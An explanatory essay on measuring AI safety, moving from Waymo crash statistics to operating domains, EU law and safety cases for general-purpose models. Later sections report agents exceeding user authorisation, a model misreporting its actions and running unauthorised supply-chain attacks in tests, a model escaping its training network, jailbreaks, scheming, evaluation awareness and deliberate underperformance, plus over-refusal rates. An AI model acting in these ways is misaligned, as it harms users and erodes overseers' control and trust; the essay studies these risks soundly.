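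The reduction in injuries on ordinary city streets is far too large to be due to chance, but it varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and the 88 make up almost half of all its injury crashes.

The percentage reduction in Waymo's injury rate depends heavily on the human drivers used for comparison. Waymo's rate was not much higher in Los Angeles (0.86 per million miles) than in San Francisco (0.67). But the human benchmark was 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction was 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco.

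Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference. Its mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another vehicle died. The taxi did not cause the crash, but the death still belongs in any count that ignores fault.

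Even the exact number of deaths would be weak evidence of whether Waymo's fleet is safer than average drivers. Scanlon and colleagues give an American death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles for 2024. At that rate, we would expect about 3.3 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet with the same death rate would still have one death or none about 16% of the time.

### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from all operators of Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. After they removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, manual driving and events that were not really crashes, 736 remained. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would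 have reported the incident to the police. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They judged that only 22% of the incidents met or might have met this test.

Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. According to Collision Repair Mag, human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same places, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The researchers found no fatal crashes in the reports for that period.

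IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. This may be partly because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area without adjusting for Waymo's concentration in busier districts. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but it had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate for the four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

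### Driver assistance

Waymo's cars drove on city streets, so their record is not evidence about lane-keeping on a motorway. Researchers have studied lane-keeping mainly as driver assistance, where mileage is harder to count. Crash records seldom show whether the driver had switched a feature on, so researchers usually compare cars with the feature to cars without it.

If researchers don't know how far cars with and without a feature have driven, they can count crashes that the feature should not affect and use that count in place of miles. This method is called induced exposure. Suppose cars without lane-keeping assistance have 100 road departures for every 1,000 times another car hits them from behind, and cars with it have 92. If both groups get hit from behind equally often per mile, lane-keeping assistance has reduced departures by 8%.

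The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) brings together the US government and carmakers with nearly 70% of the American market. The non-profit MITRE Corporation handles the carmakers' data so that competitors cannot see one another's. The partnership's 2022 study linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles to police reports. It found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes in cars with automatic emergency braking, and 8% fewer single-vehicle road departures in cars with lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance. A 2025 study of a larger set of cars found that the reduction in front-to-rear crashes with automatic braking had risen from 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 to 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

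IIHS had found similar results using police reports. In studies published in 2017 and 2018, Jessica Cicchino found that automatic braking roughly halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead. Lane-departure warning, which alerts the driver but does not steer, was associated with 11% fewer crashes of the types it is meant to prevent, and 21% fewer injury crashes of those types.

The method's accuracy depends on its substitute for mileage. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a later PARTS study used actual mileage and found that cars with automatic braking may be hit from behind slightly less often. If so, the induced-exposure estimates are a little too low.

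For Level 2 systems, the evidence is weaker still. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), published studies of Nissan and BMW cars, using police-reported crashes and insurance claims. They compared cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking, and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes. Poorer supervision by drivers could be cancelling out a benefit from better steering.

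A braking system can greatly reduce the type of crash it targets but have only a small effect on crashes overall. Waymo notes that striking the car ahead accounts for only about a quarter of crashes, so a feature that halves those crashes prevents roughly one crash in eight. Lane-keeping assistance targets a different type of crash and has a smaller effect on it. Drivers can switch it off, and it works only when it detects lane markings, so its modest record is weak evidence of how well an ADS could hold a lane.

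### Whose driving, and whose figures

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" "still an unlivable" standard. The human average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, whose driving society does not consider acceptable. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but a safer group of drivers would need an injury-crash rate below a fifth of the average to match Waymo's.

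One study did use a stricter benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study, in which Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with rates for human drivers. Bodily-injury claims were 92% below the rate for all drivers and 90% below the rate for people in recent cars with modern driver assistance, so the stricter benchmark narrowed the gap only slightly.

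The benchmark also includes an estimate of unreported crashes, based on Waymo's assumption that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. The benchmark for serious injuries is not corrected this way, which probably makes that comparison less favorable to Waymo.

A company that reports on its own product can often choose flattering methods. In June 2025, for example, Waymo (2025) changed its results page to focus on the most severe outcomes, where its reductions are largest, though it still offers data on the less severe ones for download. It publishes the identifier of every crash so outsiders can check its counts against NHTSA's files, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) presents an earlier version of the analysis in a peer-reviewed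 journal. IIHS's result is the best answer to the concern about flattering methods, because its researchers classified the crashes themselves. They still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, which no federal rule requires anyone to report or verify.

The serious-injury figure is the least certain. Waymo counts such a crash only after obtaining a police report, and marks the case as "unknown" if none has arrived by publication. Three more confirmed cases would double the count and lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. That would still be a large reduction, but there are too few crashes for the exact percentage to be reliable.

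A bigger problem for judging automated taxis in general is that other operators keep their mileage private. Waymo's results cannot show whether those competitors are safe. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, but a company could have an excellent mix and still crash far too often.

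### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software, some of which are no longer in use. If every update reset the count, no version would run long enough to provide useful evidence about deaths. Scanlon and colleagues suggest publishing results for several periods, including a rolling window that drops the oldest miles.

Waymo now drives enough miles for this to work for injuries. Its results to March 2026 covered 220.6 million miles and imply 156 injury crashes. The June results add about 27 in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 before. The drop could be chance, and revisions to older records may have affected it, but both rates are far below the human benchmark. A quarter's driving can therefore reveal a serious decline in everyday safety. At the national rate, average drivers would have only about 0.6 deaths over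 the same distance, so that would not show how a new version affects fatal crashes.

An update can also introduce a fault that is slow to appear in the crash rate, as the school-bus incidents showed. The maker therefore needs evidence from the safety case before each release. Waymo uses its crash statistics to check that process after deployment and does not claim that they establish whether a new version is safe enough.

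A new city raises a similar difficulty. Waymo's record in Phoenix says something about Atlanta, but Atlanta has its own junctions, drivers and weather. Insurers have long dealt with such problems by credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies to automated taxis. In its simplest form, the insurer estimates the new rate as

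Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere,

where Z starts near 0 and approaches 1 as local miles accumulate. If a fleet has an injury rate of 0.7 elsewhere and 1.5 in its new city, and Z is 0.2, the estimate is 0.86.

So far the move has gone well. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 with about 7 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 55. But none of its five cities gets much snow. Denver does, and in July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive there without a specialist on board. Its existing record gives no direct evidence of how the cars brake on icy streets, so an insurer should raise Z more slowly in Denver. The record is also limited to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

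### Simulated crashes

Makers can partly compensate for a shortage of driving miles by simulating crashes. Waymo (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

These results suggest that the software can avoid many of the mistakes that kill people, but it would be wrong to convert them into a death rate. A reconstruction relies on guesses about details that nobody recorded, such as exactly when a driver braked. Real people may also react to an automated car in ways the simulation does not reproduce. Most importantly, records of crashes by human drivers do not include crashes that only an automated car would cause. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian did something a human driver would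 have been unlikely to do, and no replay of older crashes would have included it.

A maker can test its simulator by using it to predict results before the cars start driving. For example, it could publish an expected injury rate for Denver and compare it with the actual rate over the first few million miles. A good match would support the simulator's predictions about ordinary crashes, but would give much weaker support to its predictions about deaths, because there would be so few to compare. For fatal crashes, simulation is better at finding dangerous behaviour than at showing how rarely it occurs.

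### Why a general-purpose model has no mileage

A count of accidents can mislead if it isn't compared with the amount of driving. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 537 relevant incidents with automated driving systems in NHTSA's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The count nearly doubled, but Waymo's driving, which the framework uses as a proxy for the whole industry's, roughly tripled. The framework therefore gave a 91% probability that the trend was "mitigating". A rate can also mislead if its incidents and miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone, and warns against reading much into the resulting rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles.

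For a general-purpose model, there is no agreed unit to replace miles. Candidates include users, conversations, messages, completed tasks and hours of work. If 10 people come to harm in a million conversations of five messages each, the rate is two per million messages. If conversations then double in length and the same number of people come to harm, the rate per message halves, although each conversation is as dangerous as before.

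Scanlon and colleagues cite actuarial rules that a measure of exposure should rise in direct proportion to expected losses and be objective, cheap to obtain and easy to verify. Miles driven meet these criteria fairly well once researchers adjust for road type. Messages to a chatbot fall far short of the first, because a request for a rhyme and a request for a drug dose count equally. Harms from chatbots are also harder to count than crashes. An operator has to report a crash to NHTSA, whereas a patient who takes a dose that a chatbot invented may never connect the resulting illness with the chatbot.

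General-purpose models also lack a natural comparison group. Waymo can compare its taxis with people who drive on the same streets. Someone who asks a model about a rash might otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. Whether the model looks dangerous or helpful depends on which of these a researcher compares it with. For some uses, such as running thousands of software agents at once, no group of people has done comparable work.

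A developer could try to measure harm separately for each task and weight the results by how often people use the model for it, much as Waymo weights its benchmark by district, but the weights could soon be out of date. A model's uses can change within weeks, when its developer connects it to email or its users discover that it can do their accounts, whereas the streets of Phoenix change little from year to year. The new tasks would also have no track record. Capability tests can't supply the missing evidence, because they measure performance on a mix of questions that the testers chose.

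## Stating an operating domain for a general-purpose model

A hospital that wants to use a general-purpose model for one job could try to estimate how often the model would cause harm in that job, although nobody can say how often it does so across everything people might do with it. The hospital would first have to write down what the job includes, as a carmaker does. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposed that anyone who assesses a general-purpose model should do the same. The security firm Trail of Bits published her proposal, and she posted it again as a preprint in June 2026.

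### A separate assessment for each use

Khlaaf criticizes most AI audits for measuring a model's general properties without regard to where people will use it. She argues that without stated operating conditions, a general model has so many possible applications that its risk is "intractable" to evaluate. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Even when two uses share a hazard, its causes and consequences may differ.

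Her version of an ODD describes a use under five headings. The right-hand column applies them to an assistant that answers hospital pharmacists' questions about medicines.

| Heading | What it covers | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Medicines information |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people who label data and people the output concerns | Pharmacists, patients, the supplier's staff |
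| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | An out-of-date leaflet; a confusing screen |
| Protected characteristics | Groups on whom harm may fall unequally | Older, disabled or pregnant patients |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Patient data, staff time, money |

An assessor works through combinations of these headings and records the hazards each one suggests. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a program that classifies skin cancers was trained on data that under-represented some groups. The entry lists human health as the application, training data as the vector, race as the characteristic and a missed cancer as the potential effect. The assessor then rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, chooses measures to reduce it and rates it again. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate likelihood. This is a large gap, because a hospital could finish the exercise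 with a good list of hazards but no figure comparable to the lane-keeper's allowance of departures per hour.

The headings also set no measurable limits, unlike an ODD written to ISO 34503. Khlaaf's list includes race so that somebody checks whether the assistant serves patients of one race worse, and no hospital would exclude those patients from its assistant's domain. Her scheme is better for finding hazards than for setting the limits of a domain, and a hospital would need to do both.

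Khlaaf compares her approach with type certification in aviation, in which a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator certifies "generic" vehicles for all purposes, and she thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. This is a good argument against certifying a model for everything, but aviation regulators also certify engines separately, with stated operating limits, and the aircraft's maker must then show that the engine is safe in that aircraft. A general-purpose model is more like an engine than an aircraft, so the analogy allows for some assessment of the model itself.

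### An assistant for pharmacists

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) turned general models into 21 single-purpose assistants by giving each one a role, a list of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a fallback reply for questions outside its purpose. A supplier that builds the assistant on a general-purpose model could start from these fields. The next table adds users, sources and tools. It describes an invented assistant for hospitals in Ireland, and no hospital or regulator has endorsed it.

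| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Registered pharmacists with a hospital account | Patients, visitors, other staff | Yes, through the login |
| Tools | Document search, dose calculator | Email, prescribing, patient records | Yes, through access permissions |
| Language | English | All others | Mostly, with a language detector |
| Sources | Current Irish product information; the hospital's guidelines | The open web; the model's own recall | Partly: a log shows which documents it retrieved, but not whether the answer follows from them |
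| Patients | Adults who are not pregnant | Children; anyone pregnant | Only if the question says so plainly |
| Questions | Interactions, usual doses, side effects, storage | Diagnosis, choice of treatment, veterinary medicine | No, this depends on meaning |
| Purpose | Care of a hospital patient | Self-treatment; causing harm | No, and a human reader may be unable to tell |
| **Conditional rule** | In kidney disease, dose advice only with a recent test result | Dose advice without one | Partly: software can find a number but may miss a description of the disease |
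| Fallback | Explain the limit and refer to a specialist or the poisons centre | Guessing; refusing without a referral | Partly: software can find a referral but not judge whether it is the right one |

A pharmacist might ask whether a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can take the antibiotic clarithromycin. The login, language and sources all meet the domain's conditions, and questions about drug interactions are allowed. But the question doesn't give the patient's age, so the assistant should ask for it. If the pharmacist replies "14", software can recognise that the patient is outside the domain. If the reply is "she's in third year at school", recognising that requires understanding the sentence.

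The limit on tools is the most dependable in the table. An assistant without access to the prescribing system cannot prescribe, whatever anyone types. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes that designers build technical, legal and institutional limits into an explicit interface between an AI system and its field of work. The supplier should put as many limits as it can into permissions, because a limit expressed only as an instruction depends on how the model interprets it.

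### Rain, sentences and refusals

An engineer who has tested the lane-keeper in rain of 2 mm and 6 mm an hour can reasonably expect its performance at 4 mm to fall in between. Sentences have no such scale, because "50 micrograms" and "50 milligrams" look almost the same but differ by a factor of a thousand, while two questions with hardly a word in common may mean the same thing. Testers therefore cannot infer how a model will answer an untested question from its answers to similarly worded ones. The lane-keeper's camera has a similar problem, as the street art showed, but its makers can at least state the limits on weather and speed in units.

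A rain sensor also measures the condition that matters, whereas the assistant can only infer the user's intent. A pharmacist treating an overdose and a person in distress at home may ask the same question about a painkiller. The login makes it much more likely that the pharmacist is asking, so a limit on access, which software can check, partly substitutes for a limit on intent, which it cannot. A public chatbot has no such login to narrow down who is asking.

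Some limits concern permission rather than ability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies the ODD to AI agents, gives the example of a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours. An agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending an email or changing a file. When an agent leaves its domain, the paper requires a planned move to a safe state, as for an automated car.

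That safe state is harder to find for the assistant. Instead of pulling over, it can refuse to answer and refer the question elsewhere, but at two in the morning a refusal may delay treatment or lead a tired pharmacist to guess. The harm is probably smaller than it would be for a patient alone at home, because a pharmacist has reference books and colleagues. If the supplier later lets the assistant change prescriptions, stopping halfway could be worse than finishing or never starting. For example, the assistant might cancel the old medicine and stop before prescribing the new one, leaving the patient with neither.

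Wrong refusals and wrong acceptances need separate measurements. Lei and colleagues tested 20 openly available models and found that they failed to refuse 12% of plainly off-topic questions on average, with large differences between models. For example, if 950 of 1,000 questions were within the domain and 50 were plainly outside it, then at the rates measured in English, a model from the French company Mistral would refuse about 255 in-domain questions and answer none of the off-topic ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 would refuse only 4 in-domain questions but answer 15 off-topic ones. The largest Qwen-3 model, from Alibaba, would refuse about 9 in-domain questions and answer none of the off-topic ones.

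Qwen-3's result shows that a model can do well on both measures when the boundary is obvious. The off-topic questions came from a general knowledge test, so most had nothing to do with the assistant's job. A pharmacist who strayed outside the domain would more likely ask about a child's dose or a sick dog. All three models did much worse when the researchers disguised off-topic questions as on-topic ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the supplier would still have to test its model on questions close to the boundary of its own domain.

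### Acting beyond what the user allowed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied agents that took actions their users had not authorized. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and it deletes some itself. They collected 44 documented cases and developed them into 286 test tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions would exceed the instruction. This list of forbidden actions is like the "excluded" column of an ODD, but for a single task.

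Four models attempted every task under various settings, which gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it did not. Consulting the user may lower the rate, but the tasks on which agents do so may also differ from the others.

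Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around known failures and left the forbidden actions possible to see whether the agents would take them, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. A hospital could block many of those actions. The researchers' checks divide in the same way as the pharmacists' table. Ordinary software could detect a deleted file, but they used another language model when judging an action required interpreting its meaning.

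AI companies also reported many cases of models exceeding their instructions during 2026. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists several from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

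The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within scope. An agent must work past some obstacles to be useful, but one that never gives up may also bypass restrictions it should respect, so more capable models will not necessarily keep to their domains better.

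Clearer instructions would not have prevented all of these cases. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulations without its usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on after testers had told it that anything unlisted was out of scope. It completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes OpenAI as writing, about another incident, that a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm" for the owner's permission. A supplier should therefore not rely on a written domain alone where permissions can enforce it. The simulated figures do not show how often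 such attacks would happen in ordinary use, which would also require a count of the everyday tasks that the models completed within scope.

### Hazards that come with the model

Some of these incidents happened during training or testing, before the model had a use for which anyone could write an ODD. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's network controls, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A hospital's ODD could not have prevented that. It also would not help if thieves copied the model, or if the same model could help someone make a biological weapon through a different product. Critics of assessment by use can argue that these hazards belong to the model, and that writing more ODDs, however careful, would not cover them.

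A developer can partly answer this objection by treating its own training runs and tests as uses, and writing a domain for each that limits network access, tools and running time. OpenAI had set such a limit, but it failed because of a gap in its enforcement. But a domain restrains only the organisations that adopt it. A thief or a malicious user would ignore it, so somebody has to assess what they could do with the model.

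McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, accept both sides of this argument. They use the example of a humanoid robot to show why it is necessary to work downstream, on a system in its context of use. In a care home, the robot may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can exert. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, and the main safeguard could be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

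McDermid and colleagues compare the most serious upstream concerns about the model itself, such as help with bioweapons, to what aviation engineers call "particular risks". When an aircraft engine bursts, the fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, so analysing each system on its own would miss the danger. They give the example of booking systems for every kind of transport failing together. An assessor who looked only at railways would not see the whole problem.

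### Joining the two kinds of assessment

Upstream tests can also help the pharmacists if someone interprets the results for them. McDermid and colleagues suggest sorting a model's known weaknesses into "deviation classes", general ways its behaviour can depart from what people intend. Safety engineers already use a similar method, called HAZOP, to identify hazards with prompts such as "omission" and "too much". For the assistant, an omission could be a missing warning about a drug interaction, and the prompt "other than" could cover advice about the wrong drug.

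One general weakness is distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from the training data. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, where the road signs may differ. A medicines assistant could have the same problem with brand names. For example, Flomax has been the name of a prostate drug in the United States and an anti-inflammatory in Italy. A model trained mainly on American text could give an Irish pharmacist a fluent answer about the wrong medicine. An upstream test might reveal a general bias towards American usage, but only someone familiar with the pharmacy would know which names are dangerous.

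Experience with cars suggests that the model's developer could not do all this work in advance. ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a part separately from any vehicle. One of the three researchers advised on such an analysis for an electric motor that might drive each wheel or only the rear axle. They found that covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor.

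Upstream test results also have to be interpreted in context. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety targets may allow no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas attackers have bypassed models' safeguards in tens of per cent of attempts. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the model can access. A hospital assistant that can change prescriptions can do more damage when its safeguards fail than one without access to them.

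McDermid and colleagues want a modular safety case in which an argument about the general model supports a separate argument about the system that contains it. They propose a similar division among regulators. A maritime authority would assess an AI voyage planner, but it has neither the powers nor the staff to investigate dangers outside shipping. A national AI regulator would handle those dangers and advise the maritime authority about the model. This arrangement is better than either kind of assessment alone, though it is still largely a plan. The researchers concede that safety engineers do most of their analysis by hand, and that this is intractable given the number of AI applications and the pace of change. They want software to do some of this work.

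### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both uses and models. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. This is close to a legal version of an ODD, and it helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. The pharmacists' assistant may avoid that category if its provider intends it only to find product information, but it may count as a medical device and face the stricter rules if it is intended to guide the treatment of individual patients.

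The concept of intended use comes from product-safety law and fits general-purpose systems badly, as Bertuzzi (2025) noted. Some companies were already trying to reduce their obligations by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. CEE Legal Matters describes two ways to read the law. If a general-purpose system has no specific intended use, most of the responsibility may pass to the organisation that deploys it. But if a company's policy includes a high-risk use, a regulator might argue that the company has accepted that use as part of its product.

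The EU AI Act also imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models that apply regardless of how a model is used. Makers must document each model and give companies that build on it information about its capabilities and limits. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", so it treats some hazards as belonging to the model. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk on grounds such as their capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

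The pharmacists' supplier would probably not take on the model maker's duties by adapting the model. Under guidelines that the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises, a supplier takes on those duties only if the adaptation uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, far more than the supplier would need to teach the model about Irish medicines.

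The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, although makers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to the European Commission (2025). In late 2026, therefore, the European Union regulates new general-purpose models themselves but does not yet apply most of its high-risk rules to their uses, whereas Khlaaf would have started with the uses.

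Both sets of rules may fail to cover a model that its developer uses only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The OpenAI research model that contacted a public chatbot during training had no intended purpose for a regulator to examine, and it may not have counted as a general-purpose model under the Act.

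## Safety cases for general-purpose models

The supplier of the pharmacists' assistant can write a safety case for one job in one kind of hospital, but the developer of the underlying model has to decide whether to train and release it before knowing what most customers will do with it. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to write safety cases for such models themselves. They have concentrated on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and mostly on catastrophic risks.

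### The first proposals

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it holds. They assume a system is unsafe until its developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Many AI companies have a safety framework, which is a general policy for managing severe risks. Complying with this policy is not enough, so the safety case must also explain why a model that complies poses an acceptable risk.

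Their illustration is a model trained with 10²⁶ computing operations and open to anyone with a free online account. Its developer must show that the probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below 10⁻⁷ a year. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real model, but the figure shows how much the argument has to do. By the formula for clean driving records, it would take about

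3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million years

without such an event to demonstrate the limit with 95% confidence. The limit also applies to the whole deployment, whereas the lane-keeper's limit applies to each hour of use. If the model's users double in number, the average risk that each one adds must halve.

The illustrative case also expires. It covers a year of improvement in prompts and in the software around the model, and extra training of up to 10% of the original compute, or 10²⁵ operations. Beyond either limit, the developer needs a new case. Unlike a lane-keeping system, a language model can gain new abilities when its users learn better ways to prompt it.

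*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The paper arranges its arguments by how dangerous the model's capabilities are. The developer of a weak model can argue that it could not cause a catastrophe. The developer of a more capable model needs another argument, such as that they could contain it or oversee it closely enough to stop serious harm.

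### "The model cannot do it"

In an inability argument, the top claim is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its user tried. Experts first choose red lines, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer then tests whether the model crosses any of them. Buhl and colleagues would support the claim with the test results, a report from outside testers who attack the model, and a forecast of how much its performance might improve with better tools.

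The argument holds only if the tests have found the limits of what the model can do. A tester who gives up after a few prompts may record a failure on a task that a determined user could get the model to complete within a week. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a particular problem for general-purpose models because developers train them on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover their capabilities afterwards. The argument also requires the experts to have drawn the red lines in the right places, because a model could cause a catastrophe by a route that nobody thought to test.

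As models improve, developers lose the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After that, OpenAI could not base a safety case for cyberattacks on Astra's inability to carry them out.

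### "The safeguards would hold"

The developer of a more capable model can claim that its safeguards would prevent misuse. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and closing the accounts of people who repeatedly try to misuse it. The main evidence comes from testers who try to defeat the safeguards. Habli and colleagues recount that before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, US government testers found that "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safeguards, could make the model help with potentially harmful requests.

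For this argument to work, the testers must have tried as hard, and as cleverly, as real attackers would. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and that an attacker makes 300 separate attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, but an attacker who can open 60 accounts has 300 attempts again. The case therefore needs evidence about both the filter and how easily people can open new accounts. It would also have to address theft, since someone who copied the model could run it without the filter.

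### "The model would not misbehave"

A developer may instead claim that the model would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. The evidence comes from tests that give the model an opportunity to deceive people or exceed its instructions. For example, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Feakins and colleagues report that this training reduced the measured rate of scheming (secretly working against the developers' wishes) from over 10% to under 1%.

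This argument assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Safety engineers make a similar assumption about every machine they test, usually with good reason, since the lane-keeper's brakes work the same whether or not an inspector is watching. But a model that can understand its situation might behave differently when it is being tested, so the assumption needs separate evidence.

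### When the model recognises the test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they were poor evidence of how much the cars polluted on the road. Language models may also learn to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, but a model may learn this without anyone intending it, because tests often contain artificial details that everyday tasks lack.

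Its effect on the evidence is easy to calculate with invented figures. Start with even odds that a model is trustworthy, and suppose a trustworthy model passes a test 99% of the time. If an untrustworthy model passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is trustworthy to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10) = 91%.

Now let the untrustworthy model recognise nine tests in ten and always behave well when it does. Its pass rate rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%, and a pass raises the probability only to

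0.99 / (0.99 + 0.91) = 52%.

Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise the others.

The study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved better when they were aware of being tested, so it could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Evaluation awareness can also weaken an inability argument, since a model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly. It matters least for a filter separate from the model, because the filter blocks or allows a request regardless of what the model has noticed.

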